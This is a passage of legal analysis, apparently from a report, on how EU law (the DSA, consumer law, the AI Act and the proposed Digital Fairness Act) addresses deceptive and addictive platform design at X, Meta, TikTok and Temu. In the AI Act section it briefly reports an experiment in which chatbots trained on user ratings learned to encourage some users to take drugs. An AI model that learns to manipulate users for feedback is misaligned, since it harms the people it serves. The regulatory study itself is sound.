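X objected that the rule was unclear and that the Commission had issued no guidelines. The Commission answered that it may issue guidelines but doesn't have to, and that waiting for them would delay enforcement. The objection would be stronger from a company accused over a borderline nudge, because calling an account verified when nobody has reliably verified it is clearly a problem even without guidelines.

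X argued that users already knew, citing wide press coverage and its own announcements. The Commission replied that these were mostly in English, while X has users in all 24 official EU languages, and that people who joined later would have missed them. Germany's Digital Services Coordinator, the Bundesnetzagentur, had told the Commission in an early and cursory assessment that the help pages were transparent and that media reports should have made users somewhat aware. The Commission investigated further and disagreed.

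Between May and September 2025, X also showed users a banner, in the languages of the European Economic Area, about the checkmark. According to X, the banner received more than 90 million unique impressions, at a time when the service had about 95 million monthly users in the EU. This is the strongest fact in X's favour because it suggests that a large share of users had a chance to learn what the checkmark meant. But the Commission noted that each user saw the banner only once, and the label still read "verified" afterwards.

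X objected that the survey was weak because students had written it with their supervisor, its sample was small and American, and it was carried out before the DSA applied. The students' involvement is irrelevant, and a leading security conference had accepted the paper after peer review. The other two objections are partly valid, since Europeans in 2024 may have understood the checkmark better than Americans did soon after the change. The Commission answered that the survey was only one of many pieces of evidence, and its case would probably have succeeded without it.

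X said that using companies' risk reports as evidence against them would discourage honesty, because companies would write less in them. This is a real danger. The Commission replied that ignoring the reports would turn them into a formality, and that X had identified the risk but failed to deal with it properly. A company that reports a problem and fixes it has much less reason to fear that its report will be used against it.

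#### How the Commission dealt with the exception

The Commission discusses the exception in Article 25(2) in a single paragraph of its findings on Article 25, where it uses the exception to support a broad reading of "decision". It reasoned that because the ban doesn't apply to practices covered by the Directive, the ban must protect more than economic decisions, including decisions about whether an account is authentic.

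This suggests that the Commission, like the EDPB, looks at the kind of decision that a design influences. But the Commission never explains why the Directive didn't cover the checkmark, even though X sold it and the Commission said that the deception helped to drive up subscriptions. The best explanation is probably that the deceived people were readers judging an account, not customers buying a subscription. This explanation works for most readers, but less well for someone who paid for the checkmark because of its old reputation, or who trusted a verified account that turned out to belong to a fraudster.

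#### The fine and the changes required

The €120 million fine comprised €45 million for the checkmark, €35 million for X's inadequate public archive of adverts, and €40 million for obstructing researchers' access to data. The Commission considered the breach of Article 25 particularly serious because it directly harms users and because the article is one of the few outright bans in the DSA. It treated the newness of the law as a mitigating factor, so later offenders may not get the same reduction. Musk is personally liable for the fine, together with three of his companies.

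The Commission gave X 60 working days to describe how it would comply and 90 to end the breach. It said that X should:

- stop describing users as verified without a reliable check
- explain the checkmark clearly and more prominently
- stop misleadingly boosting the accounts that carry it
- announce these changes to users

X could keep selling the same subscription without verifying anyone if it used an accurate label, such as "subscriber", and also dealt with the ranking. Article 25 therefore interferes less with a company's business than X suggested when it complained that the Commission was imposing a particular verification method.

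#### The challenge in court

On 16 February 2026, X and its owners brought three cases before the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts. One is from X Internet Unlimited Company and X Holdings, one from X.AI Holdings and one from Elon Musk, according to heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*. In a statement quoted by Bitdefender, X accused the Commission of "a tortured interpretation" of the DSA and said the Commission's conduct suggested "prosecutorial bias".

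According to the official summary of one of the cases, EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026), X.AI Holdings argues that the Commission misread Article 25 by extending "free and informed decisions" to users' general perception of the service. It also says that the Commission ignored the DSA's aim of promoting free speech, compared the checkmark with the wrong alternative and violated the company's freedom to conduct a business. The summary doesn't mention the Article 25(2) exception, so the Court may not rule on it in that case.

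The argument about "decisions" could have the widest consequences. If the Court accepts it, Article 25 would apply mainly when an interface gives the user a choice, as a consent screen or a cancellation page does. Labels, rankings and most persuasive messages could then fall outside the ban even if they mislead people. The Commission's reading seems better, because people constantly decide what to believe, open or ignore without anyone presenting them with a choice. That reading needs a limit, since almost any design affects someone's impression of a service, and the requirement of a material effect can provide one.

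In September 2026, the US Justice Department applied to support X in court. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the department accused the Commission of trying to regulate American companies outside its jurisdiction. The Commission said it had plenty of evidence and was ready to defend the fine.

### Reporting illegal content on Facebook and Instagram

On 24 October 2025, six weeks before it fined X, the Commission announced preliminary findings against Meta. Article 16 of the DSA requires platforms to give people an easy way to report illegal content. In the Commission's provisional view, Facebook and Instagram make users take unnecessary steps and provide additional information, even to report terrorist content or the sexual abuse of children. The Commission also said both services appear to use dark patterns that can confuse people and discourage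 them from reporting.

Small obstacles can greatly reduce the number of reports. If one person in ten gives up at each extra screen, four extra screens eliminate about a third of reports. Platforms also have a reason to tolerate this loss, because each report creates work and can make the platform aware of illegal content, for which it can become liable if it doesn't remove it promptly.

This is probably a clearer case for Article 25 than the checkmark. Someone who reports a video is not buying anything, and the decision is not about their own data, so the Directive and the GDPR probably do not cover the practice. The Commission also does not have to find a false statement, because a procedure that wears people out can impair their ability to act on a decision they have already made. But Article 16 already requires the reporting tool to be easy to use, so the Commission may be able to establish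 a breach without relying on Article 25.

The Commission also criticised Meta's process for appealing moderation decisions, because neither service seemed to let users explain their case or attach evidence. Meta denied breaking the DSA and said it had already changed its reporting and appeal tools to comply. Article 16 specifies what a report should contain, so Meta can't object that the reporting rules are vague, as X did about Article 25. The dispute is more likely to be about how many steps the services need to collect the information required in a report.

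## Platforms' duty to assess and reduce the risks of their design

Article 25 of the DSA is hard to apply to a feed that keeps someone awake until three in the morning without deceiving them or hiding any button. In its main cases about feeds, the Commission has instead relied on Article 34, which requires very large platforms to assess the systemic risks of their services, and Article 35, which requires them to reduce those risks.

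### What platforms have to assess

The same duties apply to very large search engines. A company must assess its risks at least once a year, and also before it launches a feature that is likely to have a critical impact on them. Article 34 names four groups of risk:

- the spread of illegal content
- negative effects on fundamental rights, including consumer protection
- negative effects on elections, public debate and public security
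- negative effects on public health, on minors and in relation to gender-based violence, and "serious negative consequences" for people's physical and mental well-being

In the last group, harm to an adult's well-being must be serious, while any actual or foreseeable negative effect on the protection of minors counts. The Commission therefore has less to prove when a feature affects children.

A platform must consider how its design, including its recommender system, ad selection and use of data, influences each risk. It must also judge how severe and probable each risk is, and keep the supporting documents for at least three years in case the Commission asks for them.

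Article 34 of the Digital Services Act allows small effects on different people to be added together, which Article 22 of the GDPR does not. Suppose the headphones marketplace grew to 50 million monthly users in the EU, of whom 10 million were short of money. Sending each of those 10 million one urgency message instead of the plain offer would produce 500,000 extra purchases, worth €30 million at €60 each. A designated marketplace would have to consider that total when assessing its effect on consumer protection, even though no single customer spent much.

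### What counts as reducing a risk

Article 35 requires platforms to take measures that are "reasonable, proportionate and effective" and tailored to the risks they have found, but it doesn't require them to eliminate those risks. Its examples include changing the interface, testing and adapting the recommender system, informing users and offering parental controls. Platforms must also consider how their measures affect fundamental rights such as free expression.

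A measure's effectiveness depends on its results. The short-video platform's reminders to go to sleep sounded sensible, but late-night use went up. A company that reported only the number of reminders it had sent would have missed this increase.

The duty differs from Article 25 in several ways:

| | Article 25 | Articles 34 and 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | All online platforms except micro and small enterprises | Designated very large platforms and search engines |
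| What the regulator must show | The interface deceives or manipulates users, or materially impairs their decisions | The company assessed a systemic risk badly or did too little to reduce it |
| Practices under the GDPR or the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Excluded by Article 25(2) | Included |
| Enforcement | National authorities or the Commission | The Commission only |

A careless assessment of a risk is itself a breach, so the Commission doesn't have to find a user whom the platform misled or show that the risk caused harm.

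### What a poor assessment looks like

For example, the Commission fined Temu, an online marketplace, €200 million within a year of issuing preliminary findings in July 2025. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* summarises the three main faults the Commission found in Temu's 2024 risk assessment.

Temu had relied on general information about online retail instead of evidence about its own service, and had seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal products. The Commission bought goods from the site as an ordinary customer would, and many of the chargers failed basic safety tests. Many of the baby toys contained excessive chemicals or had parts that could come off and suffocate a child.

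Finally, Temu had not properly examined whether its recommender system, or the influencers it paid to promote products, spread illegal goods more widely. This fault is the most relevant to adaptive systems, because the number of bad listings is a poor measure of what people see. If 1% of listings are unsafe, but the recommender system shows each one ten times as often as a safe listing because it is cheap and sells well, about 9% of the products users see are unsafe.

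Temu had until 28 August 2026 to submit an action plan. The European Board for Digital Services then had a month to give an opinion, and the Commission another month to decide on the plan. The company faces periodic penalties if it doesn't comply.

Cases about feeds are harder than cases about chargers because anyone can buy a charger and test it, while there is no equally simple test for whether a feed makes people anxious.

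### TikTok Lite's reward programme

In April 2024, TikTok launched the TikTok Lite app in France and Spain. Users earned points for watching videos, liking posts, following creators and inviting friends, and could exchange the points for vouchers. The Commission opened proceedings on 22 April because TikTok had not assessed the risks before the launch. The Commission was concerned that rewarding people to keep watching could be addictive, especially for children.

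TikTok replied that the programme was for adults only and had a daily limit on rewards for watching videos, but it suspended the programme within days. It then committed to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and not to launch another that would get round the withdrawal. The Commission made these commitments legally binding on 5 August 2024, which closed the case without a finding that TikTok had broken the law. If TikTok breaks the commitments, the Commission can fine it for that alone.

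TikTok could give up the rewards easily because its main app worked without them. The case was also simple because the programme had a launch date. A recommender system that learns from its users changes every day, and Article 34 doesn't specify how much it has to change before the platform must assess it again.

### TikTok's addictive design

The Commission opened a wider investigation into TikTok on 19 February 2024, according to IT-Online, and issued preliminary findings on addictive design on 6 February 2026. The findings concern infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender system.

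According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), these features together keep people scrolling on "autopilot" by giving them a small reward with each new video, and this may lead to compulsive use and weaken their self-control. An endless feed removes the moment of decision that comes at the end of a television episode, when the viewer has to choose whether to watch another.

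Much of the Article 34 case concerns what TikTok left out of its risk assessment. The Commission provisionally found that the company disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how much time minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. TikTok would find it hard to argue that it couldn't have examined these signs, because they are among the easiest things for an app to record.

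On Article 35, the Commission considers that users can dismiss TikTok's screen-time tools too easily, and that its parental controls require time and skill from parents. It based its views on TikTok's risk reports, internal data and answers to questions, published research, and interviews with experts, including specialists in behavioural addiction. It wants TikTok to change the basic design of the service, for instance by disabling infinite scroll over time, introducing effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and adapting the recommender system.

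*The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every means available. ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, reportedly hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025. With that revenue, the maximum fine would be about $11 billion, but judging by the fines against X and Temu, the actual fine would probably be far smaller.

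### Instagram and Facebook

On 10 July 2026, the Commission reached similar preliminary findings about the same four features on Instagram and Facebook. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), Meta disregarded available information about minors' use at night and failed to consider how optimising formats such as reels and stories could lead to compulsive use.

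The Commission considers that even the time-management tools Meta had already switched on by default for teenagers are easy to dismiss and do not meaningfully reduce use. It gives little weight to the tips and links to mental health resources on Meta's separate "safety centre" page, which someone absorbed in a feed is unlikely to visit.

The Commission seeks more specific changes than in the February case. It says Meta should, for instance, switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective breaks and make its recommender system "less engagement-oriented". People could still turn autoplay back on, so changing the default restricts them less than a ban would. The request about the recommender system could change more, because it concerns what the system is designed to achieve, but the Commission doesn't say how much less engagement-oriented it would have to be.

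The maximum fine for Meta is about $12 billion, according to NL Times' *"Addictive design": Instagram & Facebook violating EU rules* (2026), which reports that the company's 2025 revenue was $200.97 billion. The Commission is still investigating separately whether Meta's recommender systems draw minors into rabbit holes.

### TikTok's "For You" feed and rabbit holes

A feed can create a rabbit hole, a narrowing stream of similar videos, by responding to what someone has already watched. On 6 November 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had neither properly assessed nor sufficiently reduced the risk of rabbit holes in its "For You" feed. This case is mainly about how the software learns, whereas two earlier cases treated the recommender system as one of several addictive features.

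The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* says repeated content can be harmful on subjects such as sadness, isolation and body image. The Commission considers that this repetition may deepen anxiety, lower self-esteem or worsen an eating disorder.

#### The Commission's evidence

According to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026), investigators analysed around 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They also obtained internal documents, and officials said they had enough information without seeing the exact algorithm. The investigators chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, such as "what I eat in a day". Removing videos would therefore not solve the problem, since each one may be harmless by itself.

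Officials kept the testing methods secret so that platforms could not adapt to them. The secrecy is understandable, but because of it outsiders can't yet judge how representative the 20,000 videos were.

Independent tests support part of the case. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) used automated accounts with different interests and found that the feed strongly amplified matching content, typically within the first 200 videos, or a little over an hour at 20 seconds a video. Amnesty International (2025) ran test accounts that posed as French teenagers and engaged with mental health content. Within three to four hours, the feed showed them videos that romanticised suicide.

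These tests show what the feed does when an account keeps responding to one subject, but not how many real teenagers behave like the test accounts or how the videos affect their health. To answer those questions, the Commission needs TikTok's own data and clinical evidence.

#### Why TikTok's safeguards may not work

TikTok uses several measures against repetition, and the Commission considers all of them inadequate:

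| Measure | What it should do | The Commission's provisional view |
|---|---|---|
| "Dispersion" | Space out similar videos on sensitive themes | Does not sufficiently reduce repetition |
| Refreshing the feed | Let users start again | Helps only briefly |
| "Not interested" button | Reduce a type of video the user rejects | Stops working after a while |

Northeastern University (2026) also reports research in which the "Not interested" button did not always work as advertised. One reason, according to The Brussels Times' *EU flags TikTok's algorithm for amplifying mental health and body image risks* (2026), is that TikTok gives viewing time priority over a user's choice to see less of something. If someone watches 20 sad videos to the end and rejects the next one, software that counts each reaction equally has 20 signals in favour of sad videos and one against.

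*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines TikTok's 2025 risk report. In the report, TikTok acknowledges that repeated viewing may harm well-being even when every video follows the rules. But it rates this risk only as part of a broad category that also includes excessive use and dangerous challenges. TikTok rates the severity as medium-high and the probability as likely, and concludes that its measures reduce the overall risk from medium-high to medium.

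As evidence for that reduction, TikTok cites its removals of videos that break its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges, but dispersion is meant for videos that break no rule. As Isola points out, removals don't show whether someone is still seeing a fifth video on the same theme. The report also measures user tools by how many people adopt them, not by whether the tools change what those people see.

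TikTok may have had better evidence. According to a Bloomberg report on an internal review, which Martin cites, TikTok kept about 10% of users as a control group that did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Comparing this group with other users could show whether the changes worked. However, withholding a safeguard for an experiment is ethically difficult. The group included a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide.

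#### The changes sought and TikTok's reply

The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users say they want, stop using viewing time as a signal, test the algorithm regularly and make its controls easier to use. No longer using viewing time would be a large change, because most people watch far more videos than they mark as liked or unwanted.

It would help users who linger over distressing videos without wanting more of them. It would do less for someone with an eating disorder who deliberately follows accounts about extreme dieting, because that person's stated preferences are part of the problem. TikTok would still have to limit repeated videos on such themes.

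TikTok told MLex that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and distorted how the platform works (quoted in Dittmer, 2026, *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*). It said it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. In mid-November 2026, TikTok still had to respond formally, and the Commission had announced no final decision in any of the three cases on addictive design and rabbit holes.

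### Why the Commission didn't rely on Article 25

The Commission could have argued that an endless feed "materially distorts or impairs" people's ability to decide when to stop. But TikTok would have replied that users watch the next video because they want to. Unlike the Facebook and Instagram users in the Amsterdam case, someone who keeps watching has made no earlier choice for the platform to override.

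If the Commission had relied on Article 25, TikTok could also have quoted the Commission's guidance on scrolling to argue that consumer law covers its feed, and that the exception in Article 25(2) therefore applies. Articles 34 and 35 have no such exception.

The duties to assess and reduce risk also suit the available evidence and the changes sought. One screenshot was enough to show what was wrong with X's checkmark, but a rabbit hole exists only across a sequence of videos, each of which may look harmless. A platform can comply with Article 25 by removing a misleading label or button, whereas Article 35 expressly mentions changes to recommender systems.

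Relying on Articles 34 and 35 has disadvantages. A smaller app could use the same feed without any duty under these articles. Enforcement also depends on the Commission alone, whereas Bits of Freedom could take Meta to court over its feeds without waiting for the Commission. The Commission could also rely on Article 25 in a later case, for example against a break reminder that makes "continue" much more prominent than "stop".

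### Are the standards clear enough?

In *Press-Release Governance* (2026), a post on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog, Julian Morgan argues that the cases have a weak legal basis. An authority may punish a company only under a rule clear enough for the company to foresee what it requires. The DSA does not define addictive design or mention infinite scroll or autoplay. Morgan thinks a company could not have worked out from a duty to reduce systemic risks that it had to switch off autoplay by default.

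The Commission could have dealt with this by issuing guidelines under Article 35(3), but Morgan notes that it has not done so for addictive design. He sees the preliminary findings as the start of a negotiation. They pressure a company to offer binding commitments, as TikTok did over TikTok Lite, before any court has decided whether the Commission may demand the changes.

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology, disagrees. In the Commission's notice of the Meta findings, she calls the DSA "a clear framework" for holding platforms accountable for addictive design. Her statement repeats the Commission's position without answering the objection, but there are better answers.

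Recital 83 mentions interfaces that may stimulate behavioural addictions, and Article 35 lists changes to interfaces and recommender systems among the possible measures. TikTok's own report identified excessive use and repeated exposure as risks. In July 2025, the Commission published guidelines for protecting children under Article 28. They recommend turning off autoplay and push notifications by default and giving more weight to what young users say they want than to how they behave.

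The Commission's case is stronger on assessment than on particular design changes. Any company could have foreseen that an assessment of compulsive use should look at how much children use the app at night. It is much less obvious that reducing the risk requires disabling infinite scroll, and the Commission's phrase "for instance" suggests that other measures might be enough. A court could therefore uphold a fine for a poor assessment, as in the Temu case, and still reject an order for a specific redesign of the feed.

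Dittmer welcomes the action against TikTok but criticises the DSA because enforcement is slow, starts from companies' own reports and leaves regulators to prove a breach without sufficiently clear standards. Morgan notes that the Commission fined X about 17 months after its preliminary findings. At that pace, it would decide on TikTok's addictive design in July 2027, on Meta in December 2027 and on rabbit holes in April 2028. Temu's case was faster, but appeals could add years to any of these cases.

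### Does the evidence show addiction?

Companies can also dispute whether heavy use of social media is an addiction. The two main diagnostic manuals, the *DSM-5* and the *ICD-11*, do not list it as a disorder. Many studies link heavy use to low mood, but people who already feel low may also use social media more. If the DSA's recitals are about design that stimulates addiction, a company could argue that habits which fall short of addiction aren't covered.

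In *Towards a Legal Concept of Digital Well-Being* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Baranowska and Malgieri accept that the DSA doesn't define well-being, but argue that a systemic risk doesn't require a clinical diagnosis for each user. A design can predictably weaken many people's control over their time even if only some of them become seriously unwell. Baranowska and Malgieri suggest first assessing how strongly a feature captures attention, and then whether this harms people's autonomy, health or social life.

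The argument is right about diagnosis, since Article 34 refers to well-being and doesn't mention addiction. It also fits the scale of these services, because serious harm to 1% of a platform's 100 million users would affect a million people. But the harm to adults still has to be serious, and losing half an hour to a feed most evenings probably isn't. A platform also needs a way to tell harmful use from an enjoyable hobby, and it can't do that from hours of use alone.

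Baranowska and Malgieri recommend avoiding claims that reduce people's behaviour to brain chemistry, and the Commission would do well to follow this advice. Its statement that scrolling shifts the brain into "autopilot mode" is easy for the companies to dispute, while the evidence that people dismiss the break reminders and keep scrolling late at night is simpler to check. For children, the case also doesn't depend on one theory of addiction, because the lower threshold applies to them.

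### Freedom to conduct a business

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to conduct a business, and a platform that has to change its feed may lose viewing time and advertising revenue. Martin reports that a Commission official told journalists the rabbit-hole investigation was directly "addressing a business model". The companies can cite this remark to show how far the Commission intends to go.

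The law may restrict this freedom for a good reason if the restriction is proportionate. In November 2025, the General Court dismissed Amazon's challenge to its designation as a very large platform. The Court accepted that the DSA's duties can be expensive and require complex technical changes, but held that the risks posed by services of this size justified them. The ruling makes a general challenge to Articles 34 and 35 difficult, but it does not settle whether requiring a particular change is proportionate.

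Effective breaks and a different default for autoplay would probably be justified, because users could still watch as much as they wanted. A general ban on using viewing time to recommend videos is harder to justify. It would affect recommendations about cooking and football as well as those about self-harm, and TikTok could propose a narrower measure, such as ignoring viewing time only for sensitive themes or strictly limiting how many videos on those themes appear in a row. The Commission would then have to show that the narrower measure wouldn't work. TikTok's existing dispersion system provides some evidence of this, but the failure of a badly calibrated limit doesn't prove that a stricter one would fail.

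## Consumer law, the AI Act and the proposed Digital Fairness Act

Article 22 of the GDPR probably does not cover a true "only 2 left" message sent to people who are short of money, because the message affects them too little. Article 25 of the DSA mostly leaves sales messages to consumer law, mainly the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005), which binds every trader that deals with consumers in the EU, online or offline. The EU's AI Act (2024) separately bans some manipulative uses of AI. On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed replacing the Directive with a Digital Fairness Act, which is not yet law.

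### Misleading and aggressive practices

The Directive protects consumers' "transactional decisions", such as whether to buy something, keep it or use a right under a contract. In *Trento Sviluppo* (2013), the CJEU held that the term also covers closely related decisions, such as whether to enter a shop. Tapping on an offer is probably the online equivalent, so a message could be illegal even if few people who tap on it buy anything.

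The Directive blacklists some practices in all circumstances, including false claims that an offer is about to end. Other practices are unfair if they meet one of these tests:

- A misleading practice deceives consumers, or hides information they need, in a way that is likely to change a transactional decision.
- An aggressive practice uses harassment, coercion or undue influence to significantly impair consumers' freedom of choice, and is likely to change a transactional decision.
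- Under a general clause, a practice is also unfair if the trader shows less skill and care than consumers can reasonably expect ("professional diligence") and the practice is likely to distort their economic behaviour materially.

An "only 2 left" message counts as a misleading practice if it is false. Even a true message can count as one if the presentation as a whole deceives people, for instance when a seller has two pairs of headphones in the warehouse today but another 200 due tomorrow. If the headphones really are about to sell out, the message is useful to shoppers, and any complaint has to be about the pressure it puts on them.

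Pressure without threats is illegal mainly when it amounts to undue influence. The Directive defines this as exploiting "a position of power" over consumers to apply pressure that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision. In *Orange Polska* (2019), a phone company sent couriers to customers' homes with contracts to sign on the spot. The CJEU held that this was not aggressive in itself, but could become so if, for example, the courier warned that anyone who delayed would get worse terms. An app message such as "Only 2 left" contains a similar warning, but closing an app is easier than sending away a waiting courier.

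It is also debatable whether a marketplace has power over its users in the way that a debt collector has power over a debtor. In *Digital Fairness Act*, a policy brief written before the proposal, Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue that digital markets have built-in imbalances of power and information, which make manipulative designs possible. The Commission took a similar view in its 2021 guidance on the Directive, where it accepted that a trader may exert undue influence by using what it knows about a person's vulnerabilities. One of its examples is a lender that targets someone other lenders have turned away for being unable to pay.

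That example is close to the headphones app, except that the lender knows about the person's difficulties. Under the Directive, courts must consider whether a trader exploited a misfortune "of which the trader is aware", and the app's owner may not know of any. Exploiting a known misfortune is only one factor, so ignorance isn't a complete defence, but it makes undue influence harder to establish.

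Esposito and Ferreira (2025), in *Addictive Design as an Unfair Commercial Practice*, argue that the Directive should also prohibit addictive interfaces, either as undue influence or under the general clause. The general clause seems the better route, because an endless feed removes the points at which people would otherwise stop rather than putting pressure on them in the ordinary sense. A court could ask whether a careful trader would remove those points after seeing how its users respond.

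### The average consumer when each message has one reader

Courts usually judge a practice by its likely effect on the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. This test works well for a poster that everyone sees but badly for the headphones app, because the effect on an average consumer doesn't show the effect on users who are short of money.

The Directive allows for this in two ways. If a trader directs a practice at a particular group, the court assesses it from the perspective of that group's average member. It does the same for people who are particularly vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity" if the practice is likely to distort only their behaviour and the trader could reasonably have foreseen this. Poverty isn't on that list, but under the Commission's guidance, the list is open and vulnerability can depend on the situation.

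The duty to foresee is useful when a company's software learns from how people respond. A company with a year of results showing who responds to urgency could reasonably be expected to look at them, even if it never did. It would be hard for the company to argue that the software picked the recipients and so the company itself never directed anything at a group. The Directive concerns what traders do to consumers, and the company sent one message to one set of people for a year.

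The company could argue more narrowly that, even among users who are short of money, most don't buy after seeing the urgency message, so the average member of the group does not act on it. The Directive's preamble partly answers this by stating that the average consumer test is not statistical. Courts and authorities have to judge how a typical consumer would react. They could find that the message typically makes these users open the offer or stop comparing prices, even if most never pay.

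The Directive can still apply when software chooses or writes a message for one person, even if there is no group of recipients. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), a cable company had given one customer the wrong date for the end of his billing period, and the CJEU held that a false statement to a single consumer can be a misleading practice. The Commission goes further in its guidance, where the benchmark for highly personalised practices can be the individual who received the message.

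Under an individual benchmark, almost every successful message would count as having changed the person's decision, because the software picked it as likely to work on her. That includes helpful messages, such as a note that shoes she looked at last week are now available in her size. If the only test is whether she would have acted differently, the law would prohibit helpful tailoring along with the harmful kind.

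The better approach is to judge the effect on the individual but give more weight to how the message achieved it. The note about shoe sizes helps her decide, whereas a message timed for the hour when she is most tired works because she is less able to decide. The Directive's definition supports this distinction, since a practice materially distorts behaviour only if it appreciably impairs the consumer's ability to make an informed decision.

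A shop that puts up a poster can reasonably object that it can't know in advance how every individual will react. That objection is less reasonable from a company whose software estimates each person's reaction before choosing what to send.

### *Compass Banca* and cognitive biases

In *Compass Banca* (C-646/22), decided on 14 November 2024, the CJEU considered whether the average consumer can be irrational. An Italian bank had offered customers a personal loan and, at the same time, an unrelated insurance policy that they were free to refuse. Italy's competition authority found the practice aggressive because seeing the two together could make people think they needed the policy to get the loan. This is a framing effect, in which the way a choice is presented changes what people choose.

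The bank challenged the decision, and Italy's Council of State asked the CJEU whether the law should stop defining the consumer as well informed and careful and adopt a more realistic definition that recognises limited rationality. The Court kept the traditional definition but held that it does not rule out that cognitive biases may impair a person's decisions. An authority must still establish that, in the circumstances of the case, the bias could materially distort the behaviour of a reasonably careful person. The Court also held that offering a loan and unconnected insurance together is not always unfair.

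So an authority can't win simply by naming a bias, for example by citing research on scarcity and pointing to an "only 2 left" message. But companies that run adaptive systems measure how people react to different wordings, so they have much more direct evidence than the bank had.

Such measurements don't prove a bias on their own, because someone who wants the headphones and learns that they are about to sell out has a good reason to buy today. An authority could check what these users did afterwards. If they returned the headphones far more often than other buyers did, or never used products they bought through similar urgent offers, it would be less plausible that they were simply acting on useful information.

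The Court also allowed national authorities that find such a practice unfair to require a reasonable pause between signing the two contracts, unless a less restrictive measure would work equally well. An authority could similarly require the headphones app to leave a delay between an urgency message and payment. Stopping the software from choosing messages based on the user's payment method would probably restrict the business less and address the problem more directly.

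### What the AI Act bans

Article 5 of the AI Act has prohibited certain uses of AI since 2 February 2025. The maximum fine is the higher of €35 million and 7% of worldwide annual turnover, or the lower of the two for smaller companies. The bans bind providers, which develop AI systems or have them developed, and deployers, which use them professionally. A marketplace therefore can't avoid the bans by buying its software from someone else. The Act defines AI systems broadly, as systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or content. A bandit algorithm that learns which message to send almost certainly qualifies.

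Two of the bans concern manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) applies if all these conditions are met:

- the system uses subliminal techniques that people can't consciously perceive, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques"
- the aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision
- people take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken
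- this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others

Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". It also requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but not a manipulative or deceptive technique. This ban is therefore more likely to cover the headphones case, because a system can use an accurate sentence about stock to exploit a person's money problems without deceiving anyone.

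#### Manipulation that software learns by itself

Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025, the word "purposefully" may cover software that learns to manipulate without instructions, whether from its training data or because manipulative techniques earned good feedback from users. The feedback case closely matches the experiment by Williams and colleagues, in which chatbots trained on users' ratings encouraged some users to take drugs. According to the Act's preamble, a company also need not intend to cause the harm.

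The guidelines' reading fits the text, because Article 5(1)(a) covers a distortion that is the system's "objective, or the effect". If the ban depended on the developers' intent, it would cover the crudest systems but miss those that find the most effective techniques themselves.

#### Lawful persuasion and advertising

The guidelines distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which may appeal to emotions as well as reason but is open about its aims, provides accurate information and respects people's freedom to choose. The Commission does not consider personalised advertising inherently manipulative. The preamble likewise protects common and legitimate commercial practices that comply with other laws, so a company that has broken consumer law can't easily rely on this protection.

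"Only 2 left" is somewhere in between. It is accurate, and any shopper can see that it is meant to sell headphones. But the app doesn't disclose that it shows this message because people who shop this way respond to pressure. A regulator would probably need more than this concealment to call the technique manipulative, since companies seldom explain why they picked a slogan.

One example in the guidelines of exploiting economic vulnerability is an algorithm that targets adverts for predatory financial products at people in poor areas who are in a dire financial situation. Temporary circumstances, such as unemployment or excessive debt, can also count. Loneliness does not count under Article 5(1)(b), because it can affect anyone and isn't specifically a social or economic situation, although exploiting it may still break Article 5(1)(a). This is a strange result for companion chatbots, because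 their most dependent users may well be lonely.

#### Significant harm

The requirement of significant harm excludes most sales messages. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Under the guidelines, authorities should consider its severity, duration and reversibility, and how vulnerable the affected people are. Harm that builds up over time also counts under the AI Act guidelines, but it remains an open question whether it counts under Article 22 of the GDPR.

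The urgency messages might lead a user who is short of money to spend an extra €120 to €600 a year. If that person has €50 left each month after essentials, €600 is all their spare money for the year. Such a loss could be significant, even though the user gets headphones in return. The case is much weaker at €120. The company could also argue that few of its users are so poor, and the authority would have to identify some who are.

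Predatory loans, gambling and encouragement to self-harm are much more likely to meet this condition. The AI Act therefore adds little protection against ordinary overspending, but it could protect strongly against an adaptive system that sells dangerous products or gives dangerous advice.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), COM(2026) 1100, would repeal the Directive and carry its main rules over into a regulation, which applies in every member state without national implementing laws. According to the explanatory memorandum, the Directive predates the "data and attention economy". A new chapter would add rules for online practices, and breaking any of them would automatically count as unfair.

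The proposed Digital Fairness Act would also change the general rules of consumer law. It confirms that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision, according to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026). Consumer law would then clearly cover a feed that keeps people watching, even if they buy nothing.

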